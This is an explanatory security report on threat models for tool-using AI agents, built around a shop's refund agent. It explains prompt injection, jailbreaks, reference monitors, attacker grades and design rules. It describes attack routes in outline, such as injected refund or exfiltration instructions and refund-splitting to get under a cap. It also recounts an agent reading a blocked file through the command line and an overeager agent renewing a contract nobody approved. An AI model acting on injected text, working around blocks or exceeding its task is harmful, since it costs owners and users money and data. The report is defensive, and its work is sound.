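# Threat models for AI tools: malicious prompts, prompt injection, boundary-case inputs and constraint bypass

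## How a language model uses tools, and what a threat model states

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. By itself it produces only text. Developers connect it to tools, which are functions in ordinary software that search a database, send an email, change a file or move money. The model writes a request for a tool in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out. Developers call a system an agent when it makes several such requests to reach a goal. In this report, "capability" has its security meaning, which is an operation that the system offers to the model, together with its inputs, limits and permissions, rather than the model's level of ability.

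The security problem arises because the model's input often includes emails, web pages or customer complaints from people the system's owner has no reason to trust. If one of them writes an instruction into that material, the model may act on it. Research on this problem in language models is about four years old, but much of its vocabulary comes from work on operating systems that began in the early 1970s.

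### One tool call, step by step

A support agent at an online shop can serve as an example. Its developer has given it four tools: it can read a ticket, look up an order, issue a refund (the inputs are an order number and an amount) and send a reply. Customers file tickets through a public web form, so anyone can write one. An employee asks the agent to deal with the newest ticket. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides tool use into five steps, which for this agent are as follows.

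1. The application assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will process. It contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the definitions of the four tools and the employee's request.
2. The model outputs a tool call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the parts of one: an identifier, the name of the tool, and an input that conforms to the tool's schema, a machine-readable statement of the fields, types and ranges that a call may contain. The first call here names the ticket reader and gives a ticket number.
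3. Application code parses the call and runs the function, which returns the text of the ticket.
4. The application adds that text to the context and sends the whole to the model again.
5. The model outputs a final answer or a further call, such as an order lookup, a refund or a reply. After a further call the application goes back to step 3.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Money moves in step 3, when code acts on the call, and the developer can add any software check between steps 2 and 3. A single response may hold several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it does, so a check has to cover each call. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and usually returns the result to the model before the application sees anything, so the application has no chance to intervene.

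Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, a paper on a defence for agents, write the cycle as a function. With simplified letters it reads

T = A(S, U, H, C)

where A is the agent, S the system prompt, U the user's request, H the history of earlier calls and their results, and C any text that the agent has retrieved from outside. The output T is either empty or a pair: the name of a function and its arguments. A stranger who can write only a ticket controls a part of C, but T depends on all four inputs together.

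### Why instructions and data share one stream

The formula and the developer's code keep the four inputs separate, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that software splits text into before a model processes it. The sequence also includes the tool definitions, which OpenAI injects into the system message and bills as input. In Anthropic's loop, a tool's result returns in a message with the user role, so the stranger's ticket arrives in the same kind of message as the employee's request, though in a block with its own label.

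Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by three independent researchers, set out what happens next. An embedding function turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The same function handles the trusted instructions and the untrusted text, and it gives a word like "should" the same vector in both. No type tag survives this step. The model then computes a new vector for each position c as a weighted sum over the positions it can draw on:

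new vector at c = Σ (trusted j) α<sub>cj</sub> W h<sub>j</sub> + Σ (untrusted j) α<sub>cj</sub> W h<sub>j</sub>

h<sub>j</sub> is the vector at position j, α<sub>cj</sub> is the weight that position c puts on it, and W is a table of learned numbers, the same in both sums. The stranger's words enter the computation that ends in a tool call unless every weight on the untrusted positions is zero. If those weights were zero everywhere, the agent could not use the ticket at all.

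Developers use markers to separate the parts of the input. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) shows the usual format, with one marker before the instruction and another before the data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers delimiters and role labels useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. One reason is that an attacker may be able to forge a marker. A provider can reserve its markers so that outsiders can't type them, but the effect of a genuine marker still depends on what the model learned in training. More elaborate schemes also depend on training. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) wraps every instruction and every piece of data in a typed block with its own identifier, and trains the model to carry out only the instructions that an explicit execution call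 names. The paper says this design "steers" the model.

Models can sometimes tell an instruction from data. Ying and colleagues observed that agents built on GPT-4o and GLM-4.7, both since superseded, could often recognise an injected instruction when asked about it, but still acted on such instructions during a task. The theoretical claim also rests partly on an assumption. Pant and colleagues can show that trusted and untrusted text overlap at the level of raw token vectors, because the two share a vocabulary, but they have to assume the same of the vectors that later layers compute. The architecture has no built-in guarantee that a model will treat the two kinds of text differently, and experiments are needed to measure how often models go wrong without one.

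### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse. The attacker is the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) report in *Not what you've signed up for* that ChatGPT users began using the word shortly after the program's release in late 2022. Early jailbreaks typically set up a fictional scene in which the chatbot had no restrictions.

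Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its instructions. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in data that the model reads. With indirect injection, the user may be innocent and is often the victim.

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a text but followed instructions inside the text instead. (According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had reported the flaw to OpenAI that May as "command injection".) Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and a carelessly written program pastes them into a query. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command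 and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which classes the attack as a residual risk that no product can fully remove.

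Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in February 2023 and demonstrated it on Bing Chat and on code-completion engines. An attacker could leave the injected text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it to an assistant that reads the inbox. People still used the term "prompt injection" loosely at the time. The same paper also applies it to users who get around content restrictions, which Willison's distinction classes as jailbreaking.

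Suppose a stranger files a ticket with the shop that complains about a late parcel and, further down, contains an instruction for the agent to refund a certain order for a certain amount. This is indirect injection, because the agent's user is the employee, not the stranger. It would be direct injection if the shop put the same agent behind a public chat window and the stranger typed the instruction there. An essay from the publisher O'Reilly recounts a similar case in a commercial product. In September 2025, the security firm Noma disclosed that text entered in a public sales-enquiry form could stay in a Salesforce customer database until an employee asked the AI agent to process the entry, at which point the agent sent customer data to an outside server.

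Unlike a translation agent, a refund agent would be useless if it ignored every request in its data, because customers write tickets to ask for refunds. The system can treat a ticket as a claim to check against the order record, but the ticket itself must not determine whether the shop pays the refund.

### The confused deputy and the reference monitor

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. A program is a confused deputy when an outsider gets it to act on their behalf, using authority that the program has and the outsider lacks. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about an accident at the timesharing company Tymshare.

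Tymshare had a compiler that let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

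According to Hardy, the code that wrote the compiler's output was correct when written and became wrong when the company granted the licence. Checking file names would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. Tymshare's rules for opening a file grew with each repair until they needed fourteen logical operators. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's and its own, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. His remedy is an unforgeable reference that both names a file and grants the right to write to it. He calls this a capability; the longer term "object capability" distinguishes it from the operations that a system offers to a model. The user would give the compiler such a reference for the debugging output, but could not give it one for the billing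 file without already having one.

The support agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it holds the shop's authority to pay refunds and the order number may come from a stranger. For reliability, OpenAI recommends a design close to Hardy's remedy. If the application already knows which order is at issue, the developer should define a refund function with no parameters and let the code supply the order number. An attacker who controls the text can then no longer choose the order, though the text may still influence whether a refund is made. The NCSC adapts Hardy's phrase, calling a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The word "inherently" implies that the designer has to limit the harm a confused model can do, whereas Tymshare could have fixed its compiler by redesigning the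 access rules.

The usual instrument for that is a reference monitor: code outside the model that allows or refuses every proposed tool call by fixed rules, which together form its policy. The concept is older than Hardy's essay. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. His panel assumed a malicious user with legitimate access who could run any program he liked. The monitor would compare each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a table of what that user was allowed to do. Anderson set three requirements:

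- nobody can tamper with the mechanism;
- the system always invokes it;
- it is small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

He showed how a commercial system of the day failed these requirements. The Honeywell 635 had a hardware register that kept each user's program inside its own memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended, which violated the second requirement. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would violate the third, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

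The requirements apply to tool calls with little change. If the support agent also had a command line that could reach the payment service, a monitor on the refund tool alone would not cover every refund. A second language model used as the monitor fails the third requirement because nobody can test one completely. The O'Reilly essay also objects that it reintroduces the original weakness one layer down. Anderson also wrote that when a team of hired attackers fails to break a system, the state of its security is unknown.

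### The five parts of a threat model

Anderson put the definition of threats before any design. The resulting statement is a threat model, which has five parts, filled in here for the refund agent.

| Part | Question | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What must the system protect? | The shop's money, customers' data, the truth of replies in the shop's name |
| Attacker's powers | What can the attacker do and know? | File any number of tickets with any text; no access to the system prompt, the tool code or the order database |
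| Trusted base | Which components does the argument take to work correctly? | The code that parses and runs calls, the order database, the payment service, the employee |
| Breach | Which event counts as a failure? | A refund that the shop's rules do not allow, or customer data in the wrong hands |
| Exclusions | Which harms does the model leave aside? | Stolen staff passwords, hardware faults, customers who lie in an ordinary complaint |

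Small differences in these entries change what a result means. In *DefensiveTokens* the attacker knows the prompt format and can insert an instruction into the data, and the attack succeeds when the model responds to that instruction. Ying and colleagues likewise bar the attacker from changing the agent, the system prompt or the tools, but their attacker aims to cause an unauthorised tool call. Suppose the support agent follows the injected instruction and proposes the refund, and a reference monitor refuses it. The attack has succeeded by the definition in *DefensiveTokens* but not by the shop's, because no refund was made.

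Exclusions deserve the same scrutiny. Anderson listed his as assumptions behind the reference monitor: the system has correctly identified its users, someone guards the building and the communication lines, and the hardware works. The lying customer is the debatable exclusion in the refund example. Such a customer costs the shop money without any injection, because a false claim about a parcel can lead to in-policy misuse, a harmful call that every rule permits. A shop that excludes this case should at least do so knowingly.

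The most consequential choice in the table is to leave the model out of the trusted base. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a post from the security firm NCC Group, observes that a model can appear in a threat model as an asset, a control or a threat actor. It recommends that designers treat the model as a potential threat actor and deny it anything they would deny an attacker. The NCSC tells designers to consider the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools. In the shop's case, a stranger could call the refund function at will, with any order number and any amount that its code accepts.

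## What a designer should assume about the attacker and the model

NCC Group advises denying the model anything one would deny an attacker. A designer still has to decide who might attack, through which input and with how many attempts, and how far the model itself could go wrong.

### The four adversarial conditions

An attack on an agent with tools can take four forms, which differ in who supplies the input, where it enters and which property of the system it attacks.

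| Condition | Who supplies the input | Where it enters | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt | The user | The request | The model's training to refuse, or the developer's instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | Data the model reads, such as tickets, web pages, tool descriptions or stored memory | The rule that only the user's request decides what the agent does |
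| Boundary-case input | Anyone who can influence an argument, or the model by mistake | The arguments of a tool call | The assumption that the check and the tool handle every value correctly |
| Constraint bypass | Anyone who can steer the model, or the model by itself | The choice and order of calls | The assumption that the written limit covers every route to the effect |

Malicious prompts include jailbreaks and direct injection. At the shop, they could come from a dishonest employee or, if there is a public chat window, from any customer.

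*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a paper on a defence that checks tool calls, describes two ways an indirect injection can redirect an agent. In cross-tool escalation, the agent calls a tool that the task never needed. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a Slack conversation, and one message contains an instruction to find a private document and send it to an outside address. In within-tool hijacking, the agent calls the expected tool with a changed argument, such as a different account for a payment the user requested. A list of permitted tools can stop cross-tool escalation but not within-tool hijacking.

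Boundary-case inputs exploit the code that reads the arguments. A refund amount might be negative, or arrive as text where the code expects a number. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) test checks against several classes of such inputs, including a recipient field that holds a list of addresses and a file path that leads out of its permitted folder. Boundary cases can also come from sources that aren't hostile. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for programmers of Google's open-source browser, treats any input with a non-trivial grammar as untrustworthy, whoever sent it.

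An attacker can bypass a constraint using only valid calls. Suppose the shop caps each refund at £50 and an attacker gets the agent to issue ten £50 refunds on the same order. Each call is within the cap, but the shop loses £500 because the rule doesn't limit the total.

Malicious prompts and injections act on the model, while boundary-case inputs and constraint bypass act on the code around it. If the shop checks its tool calls, a stranger who wants an unauthorised refund has to get past both the model and the code.

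### Grades of attacker

Aljumaily and colleagues grade attackers from A0 to A4 by their knowledge of the defence, number of attempts and control of the model.

| Grade | What the attacker does | Attempts | Control of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Plants a plain instruction | One | Only what the text achieves |
| A1 | Claims authority, for example as an administrator | One | Only what the text achieves |
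| A2 | Disguises the instruction or forges the markers around it | One | Only what the text achieves |
| A3 | Adapts after each failure, tries three versions of the arguments each time and remembers which ones the defence blocked | Up to 25 | Grows with each attempt |
| A4 | Tries every attack in the library in every version, and floods the human approver with requests | The whole library | Complete: the model always obeys |

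A4 assumes that the model is compromised. The paper covers A3 and A4 only in simulation; its runs with real models used fixed messages. Adaptive attackers also exist outside simulations. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises work by fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who got past twelve published defences by repeatedly revising their attacks. Most of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero. A test against A0 to A2 therefore supports a claim only about the messages tested, and a designer who expects attackers to persist also needs a test against A3.

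Attackers also differ in access, but the scale holds this fixed, since all five attackers write into the results of the agent's reading tools. Li and colleagues give their attacker more places to write, including tool descriptions, and let that attacker insert text at several steps of the same task. For the shop, it matters whether a stranger can only file tickets or can also edit the description of a third-party tool that the developer has installed.

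### What recent threat models trust and exclude

Neither paper assumes that the model will behave well. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can't modify the model, the user's request or the controller between the model and the tools, but not that the model resists injected text. Aljumaily and colleagues trust the monitor, its policy, the tools' code, the component that tracks untrusted data and the channel for human approval. Here, as in the shop's threat model, only an executed call can be a breach, and it must change something and differ from what the user's request authorises.

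The threat model excludes tampering with the trusted components, covert channels (hidden ways of passing information out) and denial of service. Trusting the monitor here means assuming that nobody tampers with it, not that it is well written, since the tests deliberately include badly written monitors. The tools, however, are also assumed to work correctly. The threat model therefore doesn't cover an odd value that passes the check and then triggers a bug in the refund code, although this is a typical boundary-case attack.

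Both papers assume that the user's request is a genuine statement of what the user wants, so neither covers malicious prompts. This is their largest exclusion. A monitor that derives its permissions from the request would let a hostile customer using a shop's chatbot have whatever they asked for, unless the shop had separate rules on what customers may have. An honest user can also include a value supplied by the attacker in the request. In one test, Li and colleagues traced all the unauthorised calls that their finest-grained rules still allowed to a single task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as the new landlord's. They regard this as an intrinsic limit of checking where a value came from.

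ToolFence assumes that the agent may be compromised, but it too has language models in its trusted base. One model turns the user's request into permissions before the agent reads any outside text. If the agent later proposes a step that these permissions don't cover, a separate model reviews the proposal and may grant a new one. The reviewer never takes part in the agent's conversation, but injected text may have produced the proposal it judges. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a malicious step look necessary, so that the reviewer grants too much.

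### How persistence changes the odds

Developers often measure a defence's quality by the share of attacks it stops. This figure can be misleading when an attacker can make many attempts.

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the probability of at least one success is

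1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With p = 1% and k = 100 this gives 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

| Success per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep a campaign of 100 attempts below a 1% chance of success, the shop would need a defence that fails about once in 10,000 attempts. Some products claim to catch 95% of attacks, which Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker who makes 14 independent attempts against such a product has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone can file tickets through the shop's web form, so repeated attempts take little effort.

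Real attempts are rarely fully independent. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are immune to an attack and that it succeeds 2% of the time on the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but the probability that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task succeeds is about 43%, rather than the 63% expected if attempts were independent. More attempts can never raise it above 50%. Whenever p varies between situations but stays fixed within each, putting the average p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> overstates the attacker's chances, because (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> is a convex function of p.

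Aljumaily and colleagues found that repeating an attack helped much more in one setup than in another. A small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, followed the most effective type of injected message about half the time, and repeated attempts were close to independent. They estimate that an attacker succeeds within ten attempts 99.6% of the time, or 93.6% if the attacker resends the same message, though these estimates rest on only 24 samples for each type of message. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, with a warning in its prompt, the estimated success rate rose only from 77% on the first attempt to 85% after ten, whereas independent attempts would give nearly 100%. Repetition added little because the attack almost always worked on some of the thirteen tasks and rarely or never on others.

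Adaptation has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from each failure raises p, and the formula then understates the danger. It is hard to know how much p rises. In the paper's main simulation, every defence based on prompts or detectors eventually failed, but the simulation was built on the assumption that such defences weaken with each attempt. In a second simulation without this assumption, persistent attackers succeeded only about 22–45% of the time against spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it.

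The formula also applies to people who approve calls. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who initially misses one harmful call in ten. With no monitor and a compromised model that kept sending requests, a severe action got through in 92.6% of episodes even when the reviewer never tired. They propose an approval budget, under which code refuses all requests after a fixed number, so the attacker no longer chooses k.

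A fixed rule returns the same result for the same call in the same state, so repeating a refused refund call will not get it approved. The attacker has to find a different call with the same effect, through a boundary-case input or a constraint bypass, and if none exists, further attempts will also fail.

### The argument for assuming a compromised model

Nobody can measure p for messages that attackers have not written yet, and attackers choose which messages to send. p also depends on the model. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, a written warning in the prompt had a clear effect on the larger model but no detectable effect on the smaller one. A shop that relied on the warning would have to remeasure its effect after every model change, and each measurement would cover only the attacks tested.

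The compromised-model assumption sets p, the probability that an attack succeeds, to 1. Without the assumption, the expected loss per attempt is p × L, where L is what a successful attack costs the shop, and the designer has to defend an estimate of p. Under the assumption, the designer instead looks for the most damaging sequence of calls that the policy permits. The loss from that sequence is the most the shop can lose, whatever the model does. Aljumaily and colleagues describe this as replacing an unstable empirical question with an engineering one: "is the policy right, is the code right."

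Those questions can be hard, but an attacker can't change the answers by rewording a ticket. The shop can read, test and correct its refund rule. It can also switch models without redoing the security argument, because the argument doesn't depend on the model.

However, the assumption does not cover in-policy misuse. In the runs with real models, the strictest monitor let through only one type of attack, a false statement in a report that the policy allowed the agent to write. This attack succeeded more often against the larger model than the smaller one.

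Even with this assumption, the designer still has to decide what the policy should be. A monitor needs a trustworthy source for what is allowed, but in many tasks the relevant facts come from outsiders. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay the recipient named in a certain bill. Li and colleagues handle this with a rule that the recipient must come only from that bill, which defeats an instruction in some other message. If the bill itself is fraudulent, the agent still pays the fraudster. Aljumaily and colleagues list legitimate arguments that originate in untrusted data among the cases where a monitor does not help.

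### The argument for lowering the odds

The main objection to strict rules is that they make agents less useful. The best-known example is CaMeL, a system that works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone and tracks the origin of every value. When Li and colleagues ran it with the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, it completed 43% of the tasks without attacks, against 66% for an undefended agent, and took about thirteen times as long on a measured subset. The loss was much smaller in the original CaMeL evaluation, cited by Aljumaily and colleagues, where CaMeL completed 77% against 84%. The loss of usefulness therefore depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

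How much a strict defence reduces task completion also depends on the tasks. When Li and colleagues switched off the model that can grant new permissions in ToolFence, the agent completed fewer tasks under attack than it did with no defence, because the initial permissions had left out steps that turned out to be necessary. Aljumaily and colleagues found almost no loss with their strictest monitor, but they had written the thirteen tasks themselves, and their policy matched exactly what each task required. The shop's refund agent repeats a few predictable steps, so it is closer to that situation than an agent that researches whatever its user asks about.

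Vendors have handled this trade-off differently. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode uses fixed rules to limit the network requests through which ChatGPT could send data out, but it is optional. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* quotes the company's head of security as saying that it is "not meant for everyone" because it reduces functionality. In August 2026, Anthropic made a model-based check the default in Claude Code, its programming agent. The company compares the check with the realistic alternative, a person approving one request after another. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command the experimenters had slipped in, whereas the automatic check would have blocked 89% of such commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the check matched or outperformed manual review on every measure.

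This is good evidence that the check beats a tired human, but it does not put a usable limit on p. A commissioned evaluation found no successes in 720 injection attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 3/720, or about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level, which would give an attacker about a one-in-three chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But the evaluators ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeats of a scenario usually have the same outcome, the effective sample is closer to 72 and the limit closer to 4%. Both figures apply only to attacks that resemble the test scenarios. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a few weeks after the launch, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published attacks that had succeeded in three or four of five runs.

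Lowering the odds that an attack succeeds is more defensible when each success does little harm and someone can undo it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. For an agent that drafts replies for an employee to edit, that outcome is a bad draft. If a shop's agent can issue refunds of up to £20 and 1% of attacks succeed, 100 attacks cost the shop at most £20 on average, which it might reasonably accept. This calculation doesn't work for customer data, because the shop can't take back a disclosure.

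However, the £20 limit is a fixed rule outside the model. Without it, a single successful attack could cost far more, and the argument from small losses would fail. A designer who wants to rely on the model's resistance therefore still has to assume the model is compromised when calculating the largest possible loss. The choice can also differ from tool to tool. The shop could let the model word replies freely but keep strict rules for who receives them and what data they contain.

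### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two simple rules help a designer decide when lowering the odds is not enough. Willison published the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate externally.

The refund agent has all three, because it looks up orders, reads tickets from strangers and sends replies. Willison advises removing one of them, and he thinks external communication is generally the easiest to remove. This includes more than email, because an agent that can load an image from a web address, or show the user a link to click, can put stolen data into the address. The shop could have code address every reply to the customer on the order record and strip out links and images. It would also have to check that the order belongs to the person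 who filed the ticket, or a stranger could still cause the agent to send one customer's details to another.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. A stranger who obtains an unauthorised refund has stolen no data, and the rule does not address the loss. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which appeared that October, is broader. It also draws on an older rule for the Chromium browser, which, as Willison (2025) quotes it in *Chromium Docs*, allows code to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version allows an agent at most two of the following within one session:

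- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must not run autonomously. It needs human approval or "another reliable means of validation". A session means one context window, so the count restarts when the agent starts a new one. Meta also allows some changes within a session. For example, an agent can browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

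The refund agent has all three properties under this rule as well. The shop could drop [A] and accept tickets only from trusted people, but that would defeat the purpose of the form. It could drop [B], but the agent can't judge a refund without seeing the order. That leaves restricting [C], so the agent prepares a refund and an employee or a fixed rule approves it. In this case Meta's rule leads to the same design as the compromised-model assumption.

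The two do not always agree. Willison initially praised the rule for including changes of state, but later objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of [A] and [C] as safe, although an agent with no private data can still do harm if untrusted text determines what it changes. An agent that reads web pages and posts to a company's public account would be an example, unless the account counts as a sensitive system. The combination of [B] and [C] is safe only as long as the filter keeps all hostile text away from the model, because nothing else limits what the model does with its access. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs, and notes that users may approve requests blindly. A designer can use the rule to identify dangerous combinations quickly, but still needs to ask how much damage each remaining combination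 allows.

### When there is no attacker

An agent can make a harmful call with no hostile text in its input. Anthropic's engineering post on the same check in Claude Code lists four causes of dangerous actions: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model pursuing its own goal. For example, an agent might mistake a shared resource for a test copy and delete it. Anthropic had examples of mistakes and overeager behaviour from internal testing, but said it did not see misaligned goals in practice.

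OpenAI's guide describes an overeager agent that processes invoices. It notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. An employee would probably have referred the decision to someone else, and conventional software would have stopped.

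The compromised-model assumption covers these cases because a monitor checks the call, not the reason for it. If the policy keeps losses acceptable for every call the model could propose, that includes calls from a confused or overeager model. Anthropic follows the same reasoning and blocks the action whatever the cause. Aljumaily and colleagues observed the effect in runs with no attack. Their smaller model made unauthorised calls in 40% of episodes without a monitor and in none with the strictest monitor. The share of tasks it completed rose from 50% to 71%, so the restriction made the weaker model more useful. The larger model made no unauthorised calls and did not benefit from the monitor.

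Defences aimed at hostile text do not carry over in this way. A detector for injected instructions finds nothing in a legitimate invoice. Taint tracking, which marks data from untrusted sources and follows it through the system, gives no warning if all the data came from trusted sources. Meta states that the Rule of Two does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, and its example of an agent with [B] and [C] is a programming agent that can change production systems.

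The policy still needs the right rule. A limit on suppliers and amounts would allow the subscription renewal, whether an attacker or the agent's own misplaced initiative caused it. OpenAI's remedy is to tie permissions to the task, so that an agent told to process approved invoices isn't authorized to make new commitments.

A model with no goal beyond finishing its task may also keep trying after an action is blocked, much like an adaptive attacker. In an attack on Google's programming tool Antigravity that Willison recounts, the file-reading tools blocked access to a protected file, and the model found that it could read the file through the command line instead. Claude Code limits such attempts by returning to asking a person for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

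## How these assumptions differ from jailbreak and prompt-injection threat models

A designer who assumes the model is compromised asks which calls the surrounding code will carry out and what effect they will have. This approach can be called a "capability threat model", though the term isn't standard. Most published guidance instead starts from jailbreaks and prompt injection, and defines an attack by its effect on the model.

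### How the main guides define the attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks on generative models by the attacker's aim and by what the attacker controls. The four aims are to disrupt a service, make it produce what the attacker wants, obtain restricted information and get around limits on its use. An attacker with "query access" can send the model requests, and one with "resource control" can change a document or web page that the model will read.

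In this scheme, the system's main user carries out direct prompting attacks through query access. One type is the jailbreak, which is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Another is direct prompt injection, in which the user's text overrides instructions from someone with higher authority, such as the application's designer. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party and requires resource control.

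The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from an industry body of AI developers, attributes prompt injection to the lack of "a clear separation between trusted internal instructions and untrusted external data". Direct prompt injection includes cases where a user overrides the system's guardrails, so it covers many jailbreaks. The brief deals with agents deployed for benign purposes and leaves out criminals who use agents to carry out cyberattacks. It includes accidents, such as an agent misreading a harmless request, whereas Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no attacker.

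MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, numbers attack techniques in its ATLAS catalogue. *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, part of the threat model for the open-source agent OpenClaw, cites AML.T0051 for prompt injection, with separate sub-entries for the direct and indirect forms. *Guardrail Jailbreak*, a page from Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme, 0DIN, cites a different entry, AML.T0054, for jailbreaks.

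OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, released the third version of its list for language-model applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection stayed first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Excessive agency, which means that a system has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs, is the entry closest to a capability threat model. It is now third, up from eighth in 2023–24 and sixth in 2025 in the older numbering cited in 0DIN's *Security Boundaries*.

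The first entry now also puts more emphasis on what a hijacked agent can do. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post from a security vendor, reports that prompt injection now covers instructions that persist in an agent's memory and an agent's "blast radius", or how far the damage can spread. The Japanese site TechFeed summarises the project leaders' advice as containing the damage from a compromised model rather than trying to build one that nobody can fool. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a separate Agent Control Standard for securing agents.

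### The three models side by side

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Capability threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | An outsider who controls something the model reads (indirect), or the user (direct) | Anyone who can influence the model; the design also allows for the model's own mistakes |
| Victim | People whom the restricted output could harm, and the developer | Often the user (indirect); the application's owner or its other customers (direct) | Whoever owns the money, data or files that the tools can reach |
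| What is trusted | The developer's restrictions and the filters that enforce them | The developer's instructions and, for indirect injection, the user's request | The policy, the code that checks and runs calls, and the data that the checks rely on |
| Breach | The model produces restricted output | The model follows text that had no authority to instruct it | The system carries out a call, or a series of calls, with an unauthorised effect |
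| Measure of success | Share of forbidden requests that the model fulfils | Share of attempts in which the model pursues the attacker's goal | Whether any permitted sequence of calls has the effect, and how much harm it does |
| Place of the defence | Model training, and filters on input and output | Training, markers around untrusted text, detectors, and limits on tools | Code between the proposed call and its execution |

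A good result on one measure is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Vassilev and colleagues list HarmBench and StrongREJECT among the benchmarks for jailbreaks, and AgentDojo as a framework for testing agents against instructions hidden in tool results. A model could refuse every harmful request in a jailbreak benchmark and still pay a refund because it followed an instruction in a ticket. A capability threat model can also reveal a flaw before an attack. If the shop's policy permits ten £50 refunds on one order, the policy is wrong even if no model has ever proposed them.

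An organisation can combine all three models, and the guides recommend this to some extent. Vassilev and colleagues found that current models remain highly vulnerable to direct attacks, so they suggest designing systems on the assumption that the model "can and will produce malicious output" when malicious people have access to it. For indirect injection, they suggest using several models with different permissions, or letting a model access untrustworthy data only through well-defined interfaces. Both suggestions limit what a successful attack can achieve, but they don't make the model itself more resistant to attack.

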